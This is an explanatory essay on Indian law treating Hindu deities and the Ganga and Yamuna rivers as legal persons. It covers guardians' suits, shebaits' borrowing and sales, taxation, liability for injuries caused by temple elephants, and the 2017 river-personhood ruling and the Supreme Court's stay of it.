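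Two days before that date, Anupama, one of Jogesh's married daughters, sued to stop the sale as next friend of the deity, the Salagram Thakur. The registered deeds showed that the land belonged to the deity, and she would have won if she had brought them to court. Instead she asked for repeated adjournments. In November 1934 she said that her husband's illness had delayed her, but the judge noted that the husband was in court that day. Five days later her lawyer said that a settlement was near, though one of the lenders clearly did not want one. The judge refused to wait any longer and dismissed the suit. Under Indian procedure, a plaintiff who loses in this way cannot sue again on the same grounds.

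Jogesh died in 1935. The following January his son Krishna, who was now one of the shebaits, sued again in the deity's name because the lender was trying once more to sell. The lenders answered that the deity had already had its chance in court. They lost in the Calcutta High Court, in *Tarit Bhusan Rai And Anr. vs Sri Sri Iswar Sridhar Salagram Shila* (1941). The two judges, Nasim Ali and Pal, agreed that Anupama had never represented the deity. She was a worshipper, she could never become a shebait under the deed, and no court had appointed her, so her failure did not bind the deity. Both also agreed that the new attempt to sell gave the deity a new reason to sue.

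They disagreed about what would have happened if she had been a proper representative. Most Indian High Courts at the time let a child reopen a case that a guardian had lost through gross negligence, and Nasim Ali saw no reason to deny an idol the same protection. Pal disagreed because an infant has interests of its own, whereas an idol's interest is only "ideal" and the people who really gain or lose are human beings. He compared a deity's proper representative to one person suing on behalf of a large group, which is bound by the result even if that person is careless.

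Pal worried about careless representatives, but he wanted to keep them out of the case. Almost any sane adult without a conflicting interest could act as next friend to a child, and he thought this invited "officious meddling". For a deity, he would have allowed only the shebait or someone a court had specially appointed. Worshippers could sue in their own names, and a loss would bind only them.

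There is also a fairness argument for the lenders, which Chief Justice Beaumont of Bombay had made in 1939 in a case about children. The winner of a lawsuit cannot make sure that the other side's guardian does his job, so it seems unfair to take the judgment away because the guardian did not. This argument has some force against Nasim Ali's view of negligence, but less against the actual result, since the lenders' security came from a man who had obtained the deity's land in a lawsuit that nobody opposed.

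Anupama's case looks more worrying after 1967. Under Subba Rao's rule she would probably have had authority to speak for the deity, because her father, the shebait, had claimed its land and mortgaged it. The dismissal would then have counted as the deity's own defeat. Subba Rao did not discuss the 1941 case. Fraud is the smaller problem, because Indian evidence law already lets a party attack a judgment obtained by fraud or collusion. That law does not protect a deity whose volunteer is honest but disorganized. Pal's requirement that a court appoint the deity's representative would have closed this gap, but it would also have made it harder for someone like Yasodanandan to act for a deity.

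### Two guardians at Ayodhya

In the Ayodhya litigation, two parties claimed to speak for the same deity. The Nirmohi Akhara, a religious order, sued in 1959 for the right to manage the site as Ram's shebait, and in 1989 a next friend sued on behalf of Ram himself. According to International Business Times India, a true shebait could sue to the exclusion of any next friend, so if the Akhara was the shebait, the next friend's suit would fail unless the Akhara had acted against the idol's interests. The shebait therefore has priority, and a next friend can sue when there is no shebait or when the shebait has acted against the deity's interests.

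The judges rejected the Akhara's claim to be shebait. They also found, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Judgment Summary*, that it had pursued its own interest in the 1959 suit and acted against the deity's in its 1989 written defense. The Akhara's suit missed the time limit, but the deity's, filed thirty years later, did not, partly because nobody had made Ram a party to the earlier suits and partly because the Akhara was not protecting his interests. A deity can thus get some of the extra time that a minor gets by statute, but only if its guardian has failed it.

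The Supreme Court of India (2019) also thought that the High Court should not have given the Akhara a third of the land. The Akhara itself said it was asking to manage the deity's property, and managing property does not give the manager a share of it.

### What does the deity want?

In the Kanpur case the judges looked at the price of the house and the reasons for the sale, without needing to know the deity's wishes. Courts can supervise a guardian this way whenever an outsider can check the results of his work. Supervision is harder when the dispute is about the deity's preferences, because both sides can claim to know them.

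Hindu thinkers have disagreed about whether deities act or want anything. Medhatithi, a commentator who probably lived between the ninth and eleventh centuries, wrote that the gods do not use wealth for pleasure and make no effort to protect it. But devotees in the great royal temples of south India have treated the deity as a sovereign with a will of his own.

Sabarimala, a hill temple in Kerala, excluded women between the ages of ten and fifty. When the ban came before the Kerala High Court, the chief priest said that the god Ayyappan lives there as a perpetual bachelor and that young women must stay away to protect his celibacy. The court upheld the ban in 1991. Ayyappan has two wives at another temple about 130 kilometers away, so the priest's claim applied only to the deity at Sabarimala. Other believers disputed such claims, and a court could not question the god to settle the matter.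 Trupti Desai, who led campaigns to open temples to women and prayed in the ones she entered, said of a ban elsewhere that she refused to accept that "this is what the god desired". Kerala's government changed its position on the Sabarimala ban several times, always after a change of government.

In July 2018 the lawyer J. Sai Deepak asked the Supreme Court to treat Ayyappan's wishes as constitutional rights. He represented People for Dharma, one of many groups that had joined the case. He argued that Ayyappan owned the temple and could decide who entered it. He also argued that Ayyappan, as a juristic person, had the right to follow his own dharma (roughly, his duty or way of life) and a right to privacy that covered his vow of celibacy. If the priest or the temple's managers failed to defend these rights, he said, devotees could do so on Ayyappan's behalf. This last argument uses the reasoning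 that let Yasodanandan recover a house to defend a god's celibacy, where a court has no price to compare.

The Court struck down the ban in September 2018 by four votes to one. Only Justice D. Y. Chandrachud answered Deepak's constitutional argument, in seven paragraphs. He held that a deity does not have constitutional rights just because it is a person for some legal purposes. He also held that a religious denomination's right to run its own affairs belongs to a collection of individuals, not to a single god. Even if Ayyappan had religious rights, he wrote, they would have to yield to the women's civic rights and the principle against excluding them. This last reason would have been enough for the women to win, but the first matters more for guardians. If Chandrachud had accepted that deities have constitutional rights, whoever spoke for Ayyappan could have asserted the god's rights against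 the women's. Justice Indu Malhotra, who dissented, did not accept the claim either. She relied on the worshippers' right to worship the god in the particular form he takes at Sabarimala.

In November 2019 the judges reviewing the decision neither upheld nor overturned it, but referred seven wider questions about religious freedom to a larger bench. Nine judges heard argument for 16 days and reserved judgment on May 14, 2026. On April 17, Justice Bagchi asked whether a denomination or sect could have juristic personality. Counsel replied that juristic personality would belong to the idol, and cited the Mullick case (LiveLaw, 2026).

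The expected date of the verdict has slipped more than once. In August, *Supreme Court To Hear Bodh Gaya Temple Act Challenge After Sabarimala Reference* (Jain, 2026) reported that it might come by October 6. On October 1, Hindustan Times' *Justice Nagarathna first judge to start writing Sabarimala reference verdict* (2026) reported that she was starting to write. By November 25 she was hinting at December 18, according to Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court likely to pronounce verdict in Sabarimala reference case by December*. The questions Bar & Bench describes concern how individual religious freedom, the autonomy of religious groups and equality before the law fit together. The judges could answer them without mentioning a deity's own rights, which would leave Chandrachud's seven paragraphs as the only reply Deepak has had.

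## Who owns a deity's property, and who answers for its debts and wrongs?

The deity owns the property, the shebait manages it, and the estate pays the debts that the shebait properly takes on for the deity. Judges have said much less about injuries. People hurt at temples have sought compensation from temple bodies, insurers and local government, and the police have pursued human managers.

### Ownership without enjoyment

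In 1875 the Privy Council considered whether a moneylender could collect a former manager's debts from an idol's land. Smith, in *Prosunno Kumari Debya And Anr v. Golab Chand Baboo*, wrote that property belongs to an idol "only in an ideal sense", so a human must possess and manage it. Ramaswami (1969), in *Yogendra Nath Naskar vs Commissioner Of Income-Tax, Calcutta*, found the same idea in the Hindu commentator Sabara, who read phrases like "village of the gods" as figurative because God makes no use of a village.

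A deity's ownership mainly limits what other people can do. The founder cannot take the gift back, and a shebait cannot sell the land as his own. Chakravarti (1924), in *Sripati Chatterjee and Others vs Khudiram Banerjee and Others*, set out these rules while deciding which of two Bengali families should manage an idol's land. He also quoted an old text saying that anyone who seizes the subsistence of the gods or priests will be reborn as a reptile for a million years. He added that a shebait generally could not sell or give away the office either.

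Unlike an English trustee, the shebait does not own the property he manages, but has similar duties. Mukharji (1963), in *Commissioner Of Income Tax vs Jogendra Nath Naskar And Anr*, quoted an earlier Privy Council ruling that a shebait is "answerable as a trustee in the general sense" if he mismanages the estate.

Judges have disagreed about what the shebait gets in return. Chakravarti thought many founders paid their shebaits nothing and appointed some without telling them, so nobody had to accept the office. In that case Tarak Nath Chatterjee, whom the founder had named in his will, did refuse. Later judges said a shebait usually also has a personal interest, typically a share of the income fixed by custom. Mukharji thought the office and the personal interest could not be separated. A manager who lives off the estate has a reason to look after it, but also an excuse for taking too much,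 as the shevaks at Dakor did.

### When can a shebait borrow, lease or sell?

Generally, nobody can sell land dedicated to worship. If that rule had no exceptions, a temple without cash could not use its land as security for a loan to repair its roof. The Privy Council therefore allowed a shebait to borrow for worship, repairs and defending lawsuits, but only as far as an existing need required. It took the test from a case about an infant heir, whose manager could burden the estate "in a case of need or for the benefit of the estate". A burden counts as beneficial if a prudent owner would have accepted it.

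In the 1875 case, Rajah Baboo, the shebait of an idol in the Dacca district of Bengal, had spent the income from the idol's land on his own pleasures. He then borrowed Rs 4,000 from Golab Chand Baboo for the idol's expenses and temple repairs, and pledged the land as security. Later he borrowed another Rs 2,700, partly for a lawsuit about the land.

A judge in Dacca found that the first loan had gone to the idol. He would not enforce the pledge of the land, but he let the lender collect from its rents. The lender won a similar judgment on the second loan. Rajah Baboo then made his wife and nephew shebaits in his place, and they sued to free the land from both judgments. They alleged fraud, but their lawyer eventually admitted that he could not prove it. Their remaining argument was that one shebait's debts did not bind the next.

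Smith rejected the argument. If it were right, a shebait could defeat his lenders by handing over the office, as Rajah Baboo had just tried to do, and nobody would lend to a temple in difficulty. He wrote that successive shebaits form "a continuing representation" of the idol's property. As a safeguard, he said courts should first make sure that the earlier judgments were free of fraud and that the judges had properly examined the purpose of the loans.

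In effect the idol paid twice, because Rajah Baboo had wasted its income and the lender then took more of its income to repay the loan that replaced it. Under the test, a manager's past misconduct does not count against an honest lender unless the lender took part in it. This is probably the right way to divide the risk, though it seems hard on the idol. A lender can see whether a roof is leaking much more easily than he can audit ten years of a stranger's accounts. The idol can try to recover the wasted income from the manager if somebody sues him on its behalf.

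Smith did not decide whether a court could ever sell the land itself to pay such a debt, or whether it should keep back part of the rents so that the worship could continue while the lender was collecting.

A lease can also give away part of the value of an idol's land. In *Shibessouree Debia* (1869), a tenant claimed a permanent lease at a rent that could never rise. The Privy Council said that a shebait could grant ordinary leases that followed local custom but could not alienate the land, and held that the tenant had not proved the fixed rent. Smith later explained that a shebait who granted a permanent lease at a fixed rent would, on the face of it, commit a breach of trust. The temple would still receive rent, but the tenant would get the benefit of every later rise in the land's value.

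The need-or-benefit test matters most for an outright sale, because the deity cannot recover the property by waiting for the rents to pay off a debt. The buyer of the Kanpur deity's house had to give it up in 1967 because the price was too low and the deity had gained nothing from the sale. In a case about temple land in Neemuch district, the Madhya Pradesh High Court stated a stricter rule, that a deity is a perpetual minor and a manager's sale of its land is void (Sharma, 2019). Read literally, this would rule out even a sale that saved the temple from ruin, which the older test seems to allow.

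### Two mortgages on the same field

In an invented example, a deity owns farmland that brings in Rs 500,000 a year, and its worship costs Rs 300,000, leaving a surplus of Rs 200,000. The temple roof is about to collapse, so the shebait, Haridas, mortgages the land to a bank for Rs 600,000 and has the roof repaired. A year later he mortgages the land again, to a moneylender, for Rs 400,000 and uses the money to pay his gambling debts. He repays neither loan, and his own savings are Rs 100,000.

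Leaving interest aside, the bank can recover its Rs 600,000 from the rents, even if a new shebait has taken over. This takes three years if the court protects the worship and gives the bank only the surplus. If the bank could take all the rent, it would recover the money in under fifteen months, but nothing would be left to pay for the worship during that time. Either way, the deity bears the cost and gets a sound roof in return.

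The moneylender is in a worse position. The estate neither needed his loan nor benefited from it, so he has no claim on the land or its rents. He can sue Haridas, but he will recover at most Rs 100,000 and lose at least Rs 300,000. He could have avoided the loss by asking what the money was for.

Suppose instead that the temple had a repair fund of Rs 600,000, and that Haridas gambled it away before the roof began to fail. The bank can still collect from the rents if it had no part in the gambling. The deity has then lost the fund and must also repay the Rs 600,000 loan, so a roof worth Rs 600,000 has cost it Rs 1,200,000. Haridas owes the deity the missing Rs 600,000, but he has only Rs 100,000, which the moneylender also wants. The rule protects the bank completely but leaves the deity to recover only what Haridas can pay.

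### Taxes, land limits and death duties

Naming the deity as owner also lets the state tax the deity. Ram Kristo Naskar of Calcutta, in a will of 1899, left land beside his house to two deities and made his two adopted sons their shebaits. For many years the tax office taxed the sons, as trustees, on the income. Then they objected that the will had not created a trust, and for two tax years they won. The tax officer then assessed the deities themselves, as "individuals", through the shebaits. When the dispute reached the Calcutta High Court, Mukharji opened his judgment by noting that critics were calling India's gods "tax-dodgers", though the real culprits were said to be their shebaits.

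The family argued in the Supreme Court that a god was not an individual. Ramaswami saw no reason to limit the word to human beings, and noted that the 1961 income tax statute expressly covered "every artificial juridical person". A deity could own land, collect rent and defend its title in court, even if only in an ideal sense, so he thought it could also pay tax on the income. The tax office had refused to exempt the income as religious because it considered the worship private and of no benefit to the public. The sons had escaped tax by denying that they were trustees, so the deities were taxed instead.

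Being legal persons helped two deities in Bihar keep their land. A 1961 statute limited how much land one holder could keep, and the state took the surplus. In December 1950 Sukhram Das, the head of a religious house, had signed separate deeds in favor of the two deities, each of which had its own temple. The deeds covered about 81 acres in total. An official let each deity keep the full limit, which left only five acres for the state. His superior disagreed and allowed the two deities only one limit between them, because one committee managed all the land.

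A High Court judge also counted only one deity, for a different reason. He could not find the other, Raja Rani, in the Hindu scriptures, and concluded that nobody could give land to it. But the High Court's records had the name wrong, and the deity was called Thakur Raja. Banerjee (1999), in *Ram Jankijee Deities & Ors. vs State of Bihar and Ors*, thought the name did not matter in any case. Hindus worship one formless God through many images, he wrote, so once people have properly consecrated an image there "cannot be any fake deity". The two deities kept 75 acres.

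Banerjee relied on a 1978 Patna case in which four idols owned land jointly. The state's lawyer conceded that four human owners would have had four allowances. The statute counted a husband, wife and minor children as a single family, so the judge considered whether two of the idols, Shiva and Parvati, should share an allowance as a married couple. That would still have left three landowners, but the deities received two allowances because they had asked for only two.

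These decisions follow from treating each deity as a person, but they make the limit easy to avoid. A landowner could keep twice as much land in religious use by setting up two idols under the same manager. If personhood for an idol empowers the community behind it, as Singh argues, the Bihar case shows that it can do so at the expense of people who claimed plots under the land reform, who were among the deities' opponents. One man, Badra Mahato, had himself petitioned the Supreme Court over land allotted to him, apparently from the surplus.

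Because a deity never dies, it can also avoid fees that are due when a property holder dies. In the former princely state of Jaipur, when the holder of a state land grant died, the successor had to pay a fee for official recognition. Two shebaits of the idol Govind Deoji died, in 1935 and 1945, and in 1956 the revenue authorities demanded about Rs 15,400 in fees. The Rajasthan High Court upheld the demand, reasoning that the shebait's personal interest in the temple's property was itself a state grant.

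The Supreme Court reversed this in *Idol Of Thakurji Shri Govind Deoji Maharaj vs Board Of Revenue, Rajasthan* (1964). The state had granted the land to the idol, which in Hindu belief lives forever, so no holder had died and no one had succeeded to the land. The shebait's share of the income came from Hindu law and custom, not from the state. By then the state had taken back lands granted to the idol and was paying it an annuity, and had ordered the fee deducted from that annuity. The deduction would have reduced the deity's income, although the demand officially concerned the shebait. The judges stopped the state from collecting from the deity's estate but did not decide whether the shebait himself owed anything.

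### Whose name goes on the land register?

A buyer or lender who finds a priest's name in the owner's column of the register may reasonably assume that the priest can sell the land. In 1969, officials in Madhya Pradesh received complaints that people were registering tax-exempt temple land under individual names and selling it illegally. The state government first had the Collector, the district's chief official, recorded as manager beside the priest. In 1994 it ordered officials to remove the priests' names, and it repeated the order in 2008. An association of 251 priests challenged both orders and won in the High Court.

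The priests claimed that an old statute of the princely state of Gwalior had given them ownership rights that a government order could not take away. In *State of Madhya Pradesh versus Pujari Utthan Avam Kalyan Samiti*, Gupta (2021) ruled that the statute had made them only managers. They could farm the land for the temple's upkeep but could not sell or mortgage it. A priest who claimed temple land as his own was mismanaging it and no longer fit to hold it. The owner's column in the land records should therefore name only the deity.

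The register also has a column for whoever occupies the land. Gupta wrote that the deity occupies it through its servants and managers, so officials need not enter the priest there either, though they may mention him under remarks. He called clearly wrong an earlier High Court judgment that had asked how a temple could possess anything and concluded that the priest must be in possession. He also held that the register could not show the Collector, a government official, as manager unless the temple belonged to the state.

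Under a 1979 order, a priest in the state could farm ten acres rent-free to support himself and the temple, and another ten if he paid rent into an account in the deity's name. The state would auction leases of the rest of the land. In 2025, the Himachal Pradesh High Court held that temple funds belong to the deity, not the government, and that misusing them is criminal breach of trust (Verdictum, *Temple Funds Belong To Deity Not Government*).

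### When a temple's elephant hurts someone

A lender chooses to deal with a temple and can ask questions first, but a person attacked by a temple's elephant has no such chance. The need-or-benefit test would not help the victim, because an injury does not benefit the idol. *Deities' Rights*, an article on Hindu deities in Indian law, notes that deities can incur financial obligations, but the cases about loans do not explain when an accident creates one.

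The clearest rulings on accidents come from Kerala, where temples own elephants and lend or hire them out for festivals. On December 29, 2011, a man was carrying the idol of a goddess on one of these elephants at a festival when it ran amok and pulled him to the ground. The elephant belonged to the Guruvayur Devaswom ("Devaswom" means property of the gods), the public body that runs a famous Krishna temple. The injured man sued for Rs 1,135,000.

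The temple's managing committee replied that the man could not sue because its budget had to provide for its liabilities by statute, and the budget contained nothing for a liability like this one. It also said he had gone to the wrong court. Pasha (2015), in *Guruvayur Devaswom Managing Committee vs Sathyan and Others*, held that the Devaswom could not "wash their hands" of the matter because of a gap in the budget. The statute dealt with running the temple, and this was an ordinary injury claim that the man could bring in the ordinary way. Pasha let the suit proceed and did not decide how much, if anything, the Devaswom owed.

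Justice C. Pratheep Kumar of the Kerala High Court went further in a ruling on a fatal elephant attack during a temple procession. He held that owners and handlers of dangerous animals are liable for any harm the animals cause, even if nobody was negligent or a third party provoked the animal (Lia, 2025). Damages can be large for a small institution. The Kerala High Court (2025) recorded a trial court's award of Rs 1,093,000, with nine percent interest, against the owner of an elephant that had killed a man named Vincent.

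An insurer sometimes pays the damages. Raw Law's *Kerala High Court Holds Insurer Liable for Injuries Caused by Temple Elephant* reports that a temple's elephant injured an artist in 2007. He sued the festival committee and the Kuttankulangara Devaswom, which owned the elephant. The insurer joined the case only in 2014, and the trial court did not hold it liable because the three-year time limit had passed, so the Devaswom had to pay the whole award. In 2025 the High Court made the insurer liable because its duty came from its contract to cover the Devaswom's losses.

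In both Devaswom cases the parties treated the temple body as the elephant's owner, so the judges did not need to decide whether the god was liable. That question matters little to a victim as long as the temple body's budget or its insurer can pay. It would matter if the money ran out and the victim tried to collect from the rents of the deity's land. Neither the elephant rulings nor the rules on loans settle whether the victim could.

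A public authority may also owe a duty. *Madras HC Orders 25 Lakh Compensation For Man's Death By Electrocution* (Sajeev, 2023) reports an award of Rs 2,500,000 to the father of a pilgrim who died at a temple medical camp. The judge relied on the municipality's statutory duty to make arrangements for pilgrims, so the award did not depend on the deity's own responsibility.

### Wages and crimes

There is less law on temple workers. Naskar's will directed that the priests' salaries come from the income of the deities' land. Chakravarti described a priest as a servant whom the shebait appoints to perform the ceremonies. Under this arrangement the shebait hires the priests and the estate pays them, and their wages are presumably among the proper expenses of worship for which the shebait can borrow. But none of these judgments concerns a priest or cleaner who sues over unpaid wages or a dismissal,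 so it is unclear whether the worker should sue the deity, the shebait or both.

The available examples of criminal liability all concern human beings. On November 1, 2025, a crowd crush at the Venkateswara Swamy Temple at Kasibugga, in Andhra Pradesh, killed at least ten people, according to The News Minute's *Srikakulam stampede deaths*. The police opened a case against the temple's founder, Hari Mukunda Panda, for culpable homicide not amounting to murder and for causing death by negligence. South First's *Outrage fades, grief and questions linger after Kasibugga temple stampede* (2025) puts the death toll at nine and reports that the police were also pursuing a private builder. No court had yet tested these accusations.

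Earlier that year, three elderly people had died in a crush near Koyilandi, in Kerala, after firecrackers frightened two of Guruvayur's elephants. The High Court was already hearing a case in which the Devaswom's livestock official was a party. The official came to court, as the judges had directed, with the registers of the elephants' feeding and transport (Narendran, 2025).

Whether a deity could itself commit a crime seems to be an open question. None of the rulings discussed here convicts a deity or says that a deity cannot commit a crime. A prosecution would achieve little, because the deity cannot go to prison and a fine would come out of the money for worship, not from a manager who had ignored overcrowding.

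### Why the arrangement works

Outsiders can deal with a deity because it usually has an estate. Most deities became legal persons because somebody gave them property, so the ones that end up in court tend to have something worth claiming, such as rent from land at Dacca, an annuity at Jaipur, or a budget and a herd of elephants at Guruvayur. The deity depends on having a manager who must account for the money. Rajah Baboo wasted the income, but his lender still got paid because the land was still there. Besides the land, the idol needed someone who could make Rajah Baboo repay what he had taken.

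A deity is not guaranteed a willing manager or enough property to pay claims. A person named as shebait, or manager, can refuse the job, as Tarak Nath Chatterjee did, leaving the donor to appoint somebody else. These rulings don't require a deity to own a minimum amount of property or carry insurance. A visitor injured by a falling wall at a poor roadside shrine might have nobody worth suing except the manager, and the judges have not said when a manager must personally pay for an accident that was not his fault.

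## Why were the Ganga and Yamuna declared legal persons, and why was the ruling stayed?

Two judges in the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganga and Yamuna legal persons in March 2017, after officials had largely ignored their court's ordinary orders about the Ganga. In July the Supreme Court of India stayed the ruling, which suspended it until the Supreme Court could decide an appeal. The Supreme Court gave no reasons. The reasons that many accounts give are arguments that Uttarakhand's government made in its appeal.

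### A missing board and two stubborn occupiers

Mohammad Salim, a resident of the pilgrimage town of Haridwar, went to the High Court in 2014 through public interest litigation, an Indian procedure that lets ordinary residents ask judges to make officials do their jobs. According to Dialogue Earth's *The dilemma of rights to nature*, he complained about pollution, encroachment, mining and stone crushing on the bed and banks of the Ganga. UNEP, the United Nations environment agency, summarizes the case as a complaint that two state governments had failed to set up a board to manage the river.

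Those states were Uttarakhand and Uttar Pradesh, which had been a single state until 2000. The law that separated them required the central government to create a Ganga Management Board with members from both. Sixteen years later the board did not exist, and the two governments were still settling how to divide their assets.

On December 5, 2016, the High Court issued four orders. Officials had twelve weeks to evict two occupiers from government land. The central government had three months to make a final decision on the division of assets, get the Ganga board working, and give Uttarakhand a seat on a separate board for the upper Yamuna. The judges immediately banned mining on the Ganga's bed and flood plain and made two local magistrates personally responsible for the ban.

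By the following March the deadlines had passed and the occupiers were still there. Virendra Sharma, a senior official of the central water ministry, told the judges that neither state was cooperating. The states had not even sent the central government a copy of the agreement it had to decide on. The judges called this "a sign of non-governance".

Judges Rajiv Sharma and Alok Singh of the High Court of Uttarakhand therefore opened their ruling of March 20, 2017, in *Mohd. Salim v. State of Uttarakhand*, with tighter deadlines. The chief secretaries, the top civil servants of the two states, had 72 hours to send the agreement. The central government had eight weeks to set up the board, whether or not the states nominated anyone. The District Magistrate of Haridwar had seven days to remove the occupiers or would be considered suspended from office. The judges then turned to the rivers, which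 they thought were losing "their very existence" and needed extraordinary measures.

### From idols to rivers

The extraordinary measure was personhood, which the judges borrowed from the cases about Hindu idols. They quoted the Supreme Court's 1969 decision that a deity could owe income tax. In that decision, the Court had quoted a saying from the reign of the English king Edward I, that a church is always under age and courts should treat it as an infant. From the 1999 case about two deities in Bihar, the judges took a passage on self-revealed images, natural objects that worshippers discover and do not need to consecrate. This description fits a river better than a statue. The broadest statement came from the 2000 ruling on the Sikh scripture, in which the Supreme Court had written that almost anything, living or inanimate, could be a juristic person if recognizing it served the needs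 and faith of society.

Hindus worship the Ganga and Yamuna, about half of India's population depends on them, and the Constitution directs both the state and citizens to protect rivers. The judges therefore declared the two rivers persons "to protect the recognition and the faith of society".

This reasoning leaves out that the idol cases were mostly about who owned donated property. Nobody had donated anything to the rivers, and the judges did not give them any property. The government owned the land the judges wanted cleared both before and after the ruling.

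The declaration was also very wide. It covered every tributary and stream, including those that flow only part of the time, such as channels that dry up after the monsoon. The judges did not explain whether all this water made up one person, two persons or thousands. They gave the rivers "all corresponding rights, duties and liabilities of a living person", but did not give an example of a duty a river might owe or explain how it could break one. On Kurki's view of personhood as a bundle, they granted the whole bundle at once. Two years later, the Ayodhya judges limited a juristic person's rights to what its purpose requires.

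The rivers also needed someone to act for them. The High Court relied on its *parens patriae* jurisdiction, a power to act as a parent toward those who cannot protect themselves. It placed three officials in loco parentis, "in the place of a parent": the director of Namami Gange, the national program to clean the Ganga, and Uttarakhand's Chief Secretary and Advocate General. They had to uphold the rivers' status and promote their "health and well being". The Advocate General, the state government's own chief lawyer, had to represent the rivers in all legal proceedings.

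| | Hindu deity with an endowment | Ganga and Yamuna, March 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Property | Land, rents or offerings | None |
| Who acts for it | The shebait | Three officials |
| If the guardian fails | A worshipper can sue in its name | The judges did not say |
| What it can owe | Taxes, and debts its manager properly took on | Whatever a living person can owe |
| Where the money comes from | The estate | The judges did not say |

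The third row is surprising because the judges quoted a decision that provided an answer. In that 1972 case from Allahabad, the court said a deity can sue through its priest, its shebait or "any other person interested". Someone like Salim might have tried to use this rule if the officials neglected the Ganga, but the river ruling did not last long enough for anyone to try.

### Glaciers, forests and air

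Ten days later, in *Miglani v. State of Uttarakhand*, the same two judges granted personhood to glaciers, rivers, lakes, air, meadows, forests, wetlands, springs and waterfalls, according to the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *Uttarakhand (India) High Court Case*. The petition, filed in 2015, also concerned pollution of the Ganga, and the petitioner asked for the Himalayas, glaciers and streams to have the same status as the two rivers. The judges were partly responding to the retreat of the Gangotri glacier, the source of the Ganga, which had shrunk by more than 850 meters in 25 years.

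The *Miglani* judges granted stronger rights this time. They wrote that these entities had rights equivalent to those of human beings, as well as something like fundamental rights, and that harm to them counted as harm to human beings. Justice Chandrachud denied constitutional rights to the god Ayyappan in 2018, and the *Miglani* judges had not explained why natural features such as waterfalls should have them.

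The judges did learn something from the first case. They included legal advisers and academics as well as officials among the guardians, and said that people living beside rivers and lakes "must have their voice too". But the ruling was harder to apply than the earlier one. Dialogue Earth called it far too broad to put into practice and pointed to the judges' remark that plucking a single leaf damages the environment universally. If damage to a forest counts as injury to a human being, it is unclear whether a villager gathering firewood has committed an offence.

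### Who pays after a flood?

Uttarakhand's government at first welcomed the status that its High Court had given the rivers. Its spokesman, the minister Madan Kaushik, still welcomed it when the government asked the Supreme Court to set the ruling aside. Bar and Bench reported that the state argued the ruling left unclear who would have to compensate flood victims. Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, reported the argument as a worry that victims could sue the rivers' guardians.

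Suppose the operators of a dam above Haridwar release water without warning, and the flood destroys a shop worth Rs 1,000,000. Without the ruling, the shopkeeper would sue the operators, and perhaps the government for failing to warn her. Under the ruling, the operators could argue that the river did the damage and now has its own liabilities. If she sued the river, the Advocate General would defend it. She might win the full Rs 1,000,000 and collect nothing, because the river has no land, rents or bank account. The lender to the idol at Dacca could at least collect from the rents of the idol's land.

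She might then try to make the Chief Secretary pay. The deity cases do not support a claim as strong as Dialogue Earth's, that the High Court had automatically exposed the guardians to lawsuits over whatever the rivers did. A deity's estate is liable for what its shebait properly borrows, and in the elephant cases the courts looked to the elephant's owner. No official owns the Ganga. An official who ignored a flood warning might well be liable, whether or not he was the river's guardian.

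The state's stronger objection was that the High Court had exposed the rivers to unlimited liability without giving them any money to pay damages, and that a careless dam operator could have shifted blame to them. Its fear that officials would be personally liable was a weaker argument.

A later court could have fixed this without abolishing the rivers' personhood, by reading the ruling as giving the rivers rights and representatives but no liability for floods. The High Court compared guardians of juristic persons with guardians of children, and no court holds an infant responsible for harm. It also said that it was granting the rivers their status "in order to preserve and conserve" them, and compensating shopkeepers for flood damage does not conserve a river. Still, the ruling did include the word "liabilities", and a mountain state could reasonably want to know what it meant before the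 next flood.

Manoj Mishra of Yamuna Jiye Abhiyaan, a campaign for the Yamuna, told Down To Earth that the flood argument was weak because the victims had built on the flood plain. That may be a good answer to a builder who encroached on the riverbed, but it is a weak one to someone caught in a flood on a public road, and it does not settle who pays.

### Bathers and borders

The officials also doubted that they could act as guardians. S. N. Babulkar, the Advocate General, asked the press whether he or the Chief Secretary could tell people to stop bathing in the Ganga. His concern was reasonable in one respect, because the judges had not explained what counted as harming a river. But they had made the Ganga a person partly because bathing in it is sacred, so a sensible guardian would see no duty to prevent it, just as a shebait has no duty to stop worshippers from touching the idol's feet.

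The objection about borders is more serious. The Ganga rises in Uttarakhand and runs through several other states before it reaches Bangladesh. In its petition, as quoted in the press, Uttarakhand pointed out that its Chief Secretary cannot give instructions to other states or the central government. It also argued that under the Constitution only the central government can make rules for rivers that cross state lines.

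Gopal Krishna, an activist, called this argument myopic in Media Vigil's *Misreporting on rivers juristic, legal persons and living entities*. He pointed out that the central government had declared the Ganga a national river, although Nepal and Bangladesh share it. He also thought that the Supreme Court, which was already hearing other cases about the Ganga, could easily resolve any conflict between states.

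Both sides treated guardianship as a power to give orders, but in the deity cases it is mainly a power to speak and sue for someone. A shebait who lives in one state can presumably sue a man who has occupied the deity's land in another. On that view, the Chief Secretary could not have ordered a tannery in Uttar Pradesh to close, but the rivers' lawyer could have asked a court to close it. However, this lawyer worked for Uttarakhand, so his lawsuit would have looked like one state suing its neighbor over water, and it is doubtful that a High Court can let one state bring such a claim in the river's name. The director of Namami Gange was a more suitable guardian in this respect because the program was national.

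The state also objected that nobody had asked the court to make the rivers persons, according to Natural Justice's *Mohd. Salim v. State of Uttarakhand and Others* (2019). Salim had asked the court to remove encroachments. As a result, no lawyer had the chance to raise the question of floods before the judges signed the ruling.

### Two sentences from the Supreme Court

The state filed supporting papers on June 30, 2017, according to the Supreme Court of India's *Office Report of Fresh Cases* (2017), and the case came before Chief Justice J. S. Khehar and Justice D. Y. Chandrachud a week later. Their two-sentence order, in the Supreme Court of India's *State of Uttarakhand v. Mohd. Salim* (2017), issued notice, which calls on the other side to respond, and suspended the High Court's ruling "in the meantime". It did not address floods, borders or whether a river can be a person. The High Court's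 ruling had been in force for 109 days.

An interim stay stops a ruling from taking effect while the judges wait to hear the full argument, and does not decide who is right. Later accounts that describe the ruling as "overturned" or "reversed" are therefore wrong. So is Natural Justice's statement that the Supreme Court "found the decision legally unsustainable", which presents the state's argument as the Court's conclusion. In August 2026, Manjeri Subin Sunder Raj, a law teacher in Bengaluru, made a similar mistake in Down To Earth's *Tamil Nadu's Tamirabharani or Porunai river is now a legal person*, where he wrote that the Court had cited administrative challenges. Krishna was already complaining in 2017 that such reports left readers thinking the Court had ruled that the rivers were not living entities.

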